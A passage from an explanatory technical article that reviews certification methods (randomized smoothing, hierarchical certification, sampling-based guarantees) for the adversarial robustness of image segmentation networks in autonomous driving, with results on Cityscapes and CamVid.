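| Ordinary network | None | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0% | 0.5 |
| Network trained on noisy images | None | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0% | 0.5 |
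| Smoothed, σ = 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 11% | 93 |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 40% | 92 |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.5, image at half size | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 10% | 76 |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.5, quarter size, 500 copies | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 20% | 230 |

Most of the mIoU loss comes from training the network to handle noise. Shrinking the image before segmentation removes some of the noise and allows a larger radius, but it also removes detail. At quarter size, the ordinary network's mIoU falls from 0.81 to 0.60, while its pixel accuracy falls only from 0.97 to 0.93.

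The certified radii are very small compared with the noise in attack experiments. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, as is usual, changing every colour value in a Cityscapes image by one level out of 255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 9.8, nearly 60 times the radius of 0.17. In an ordinary image file, where values change by whole levels, the radius covers one-level changes to at most about 1,850 of the image's 6.3 million colour values. The experiments that hid pedestrians allowed changes of up to 10 levels, which permits a norm of about 98 at this resolution. These certificates therefore can't rule out the attacks described earlier.

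The guarantee also has a gap in how it treats abstentions. The theorem states that certified pixels keep exactly the same output under attack, but the proof guarantees only that the original label keeps more than half of the votes, and the system abstains when the label's share is below τ. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, an attack of norm 0.17 could reduce a share of 76% to about 51%. The attacker then couldn't change the label from pedestrian to road but might be able to make the system abstain there.

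ANITI (2026), an AI institute in Toulouse, proposes 1-Lipschitz networks to reduce the computation that certification needs when the network is in use. The output of such a network can't change by more than its input does. One of the guarantees limits how far pixel accuracy can fall under noise of a given norm. To cover a region-specific attack, the limit would have to apply to the target region alone.

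### Certifying a broader class

Many abstentions occur because a pixel's predicted class switches between similar classes across the noisy copies. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) arranges the classes in a hierarchy, so that a pixel that switches between "person" and "rider" can be certified as "human". The method compares the average probabilities of the pixel's two leading classes over the initial noisy copies. The closer these probabilities are, the broader the class it tries to certify with the new copies.

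With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, this reduced the share of Cityscapes pixels without a label from 7% to 5%. With σ = 0.5, it fell from 26% to 15%. A system could reach 0% by certifying every pixel as "everything", so Anani and colleagues also measure how informative the labels are. A correct label that covers *G* of the *N* original classes scores

$$1-\frac{\log G}{\log N}$$

A label that names one exact class scores 1. If "human" covers two of the 19 classes, it scores about 0.76. The average score rose from 0.89 to 0.90 at the lower noise level and from 0.41 to 0.44 at the higher one, so the broader labels added information overall.

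For a car, this is a sensible compromise, because a certificate for "human" still rules out the dangerous confusion with road.

Small objects remain a problem for Anani and colleagues' method. On Cityscapes, it abstained on 13.7% of pixels at object boundaries and 3.7% of other pixels, compared with 19.3% and 5.1% for the original method. Small and thin objects have more boundary relative to their area, so a smaller share of their pixels is probably certified, although the paper doesn't report results by object size.

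### Guarantees for randomly chosen changes

Hashemi and colleagues offer a different kind of guarantee, which can be limited to changes in selected pixels. In one series of tests, they randomly selected bright pixels, up to 6% of the image, and allowed each to become darker. They drew 8,000 random combinations of such changes, ran the network on each and calculated a range for every class score at every pixel. A pixel counts as robust if the lowest score in its original class's range is higher than the highest score in any other class's range.

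They set the ranges by measuring how far each of the 8,000 outputs strays from the expected values and using the second-largest result as the limit, so at most one output in the sample exceeds it. If more than 0.1% of all possible draws exceeded the limit, we would expect more than eight in the sample, and the chance of finding at most one would be about 0.3%. This gives 99.7% confidence that at least 99.9% of random changes leave the labels of all robust pixels intact.

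This guarantee doesn't hold against an attacker, who searches for the most harmful change instead of drawing one at random. Even if 99.9% of the possible changes are harmless, PGD may find one of the harmful ones.

On Cityscapes, Hashemi and colleagues left 0.06% to 0.08% of pixels uncertified, compared with 7% to 39% for Fischer, Baader and Vechev's method and 5% to 28% for the hierarchical one. They acknowledge that the comparison used the same radii but different guarantees. Their share of uncertified pixels hardly rose when the radius grew almost fivefold, which suggests that random changes of this size barely affect the network. They propose extending the method to less favourable distributions in future work.

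Selecting which pixels are perturbed could still help researchers study indirect attacks, for example by marking a billboard as the perturbed area and checking which labels elsewhere remain robust. Hashemi and colleagues scattered their selected pixels over the image's bright areas, so they didn't test this case. Verification took an average of 18 minutes per image on CamVid, so it is suitable for examining a network before use but not for protecting a moving car.
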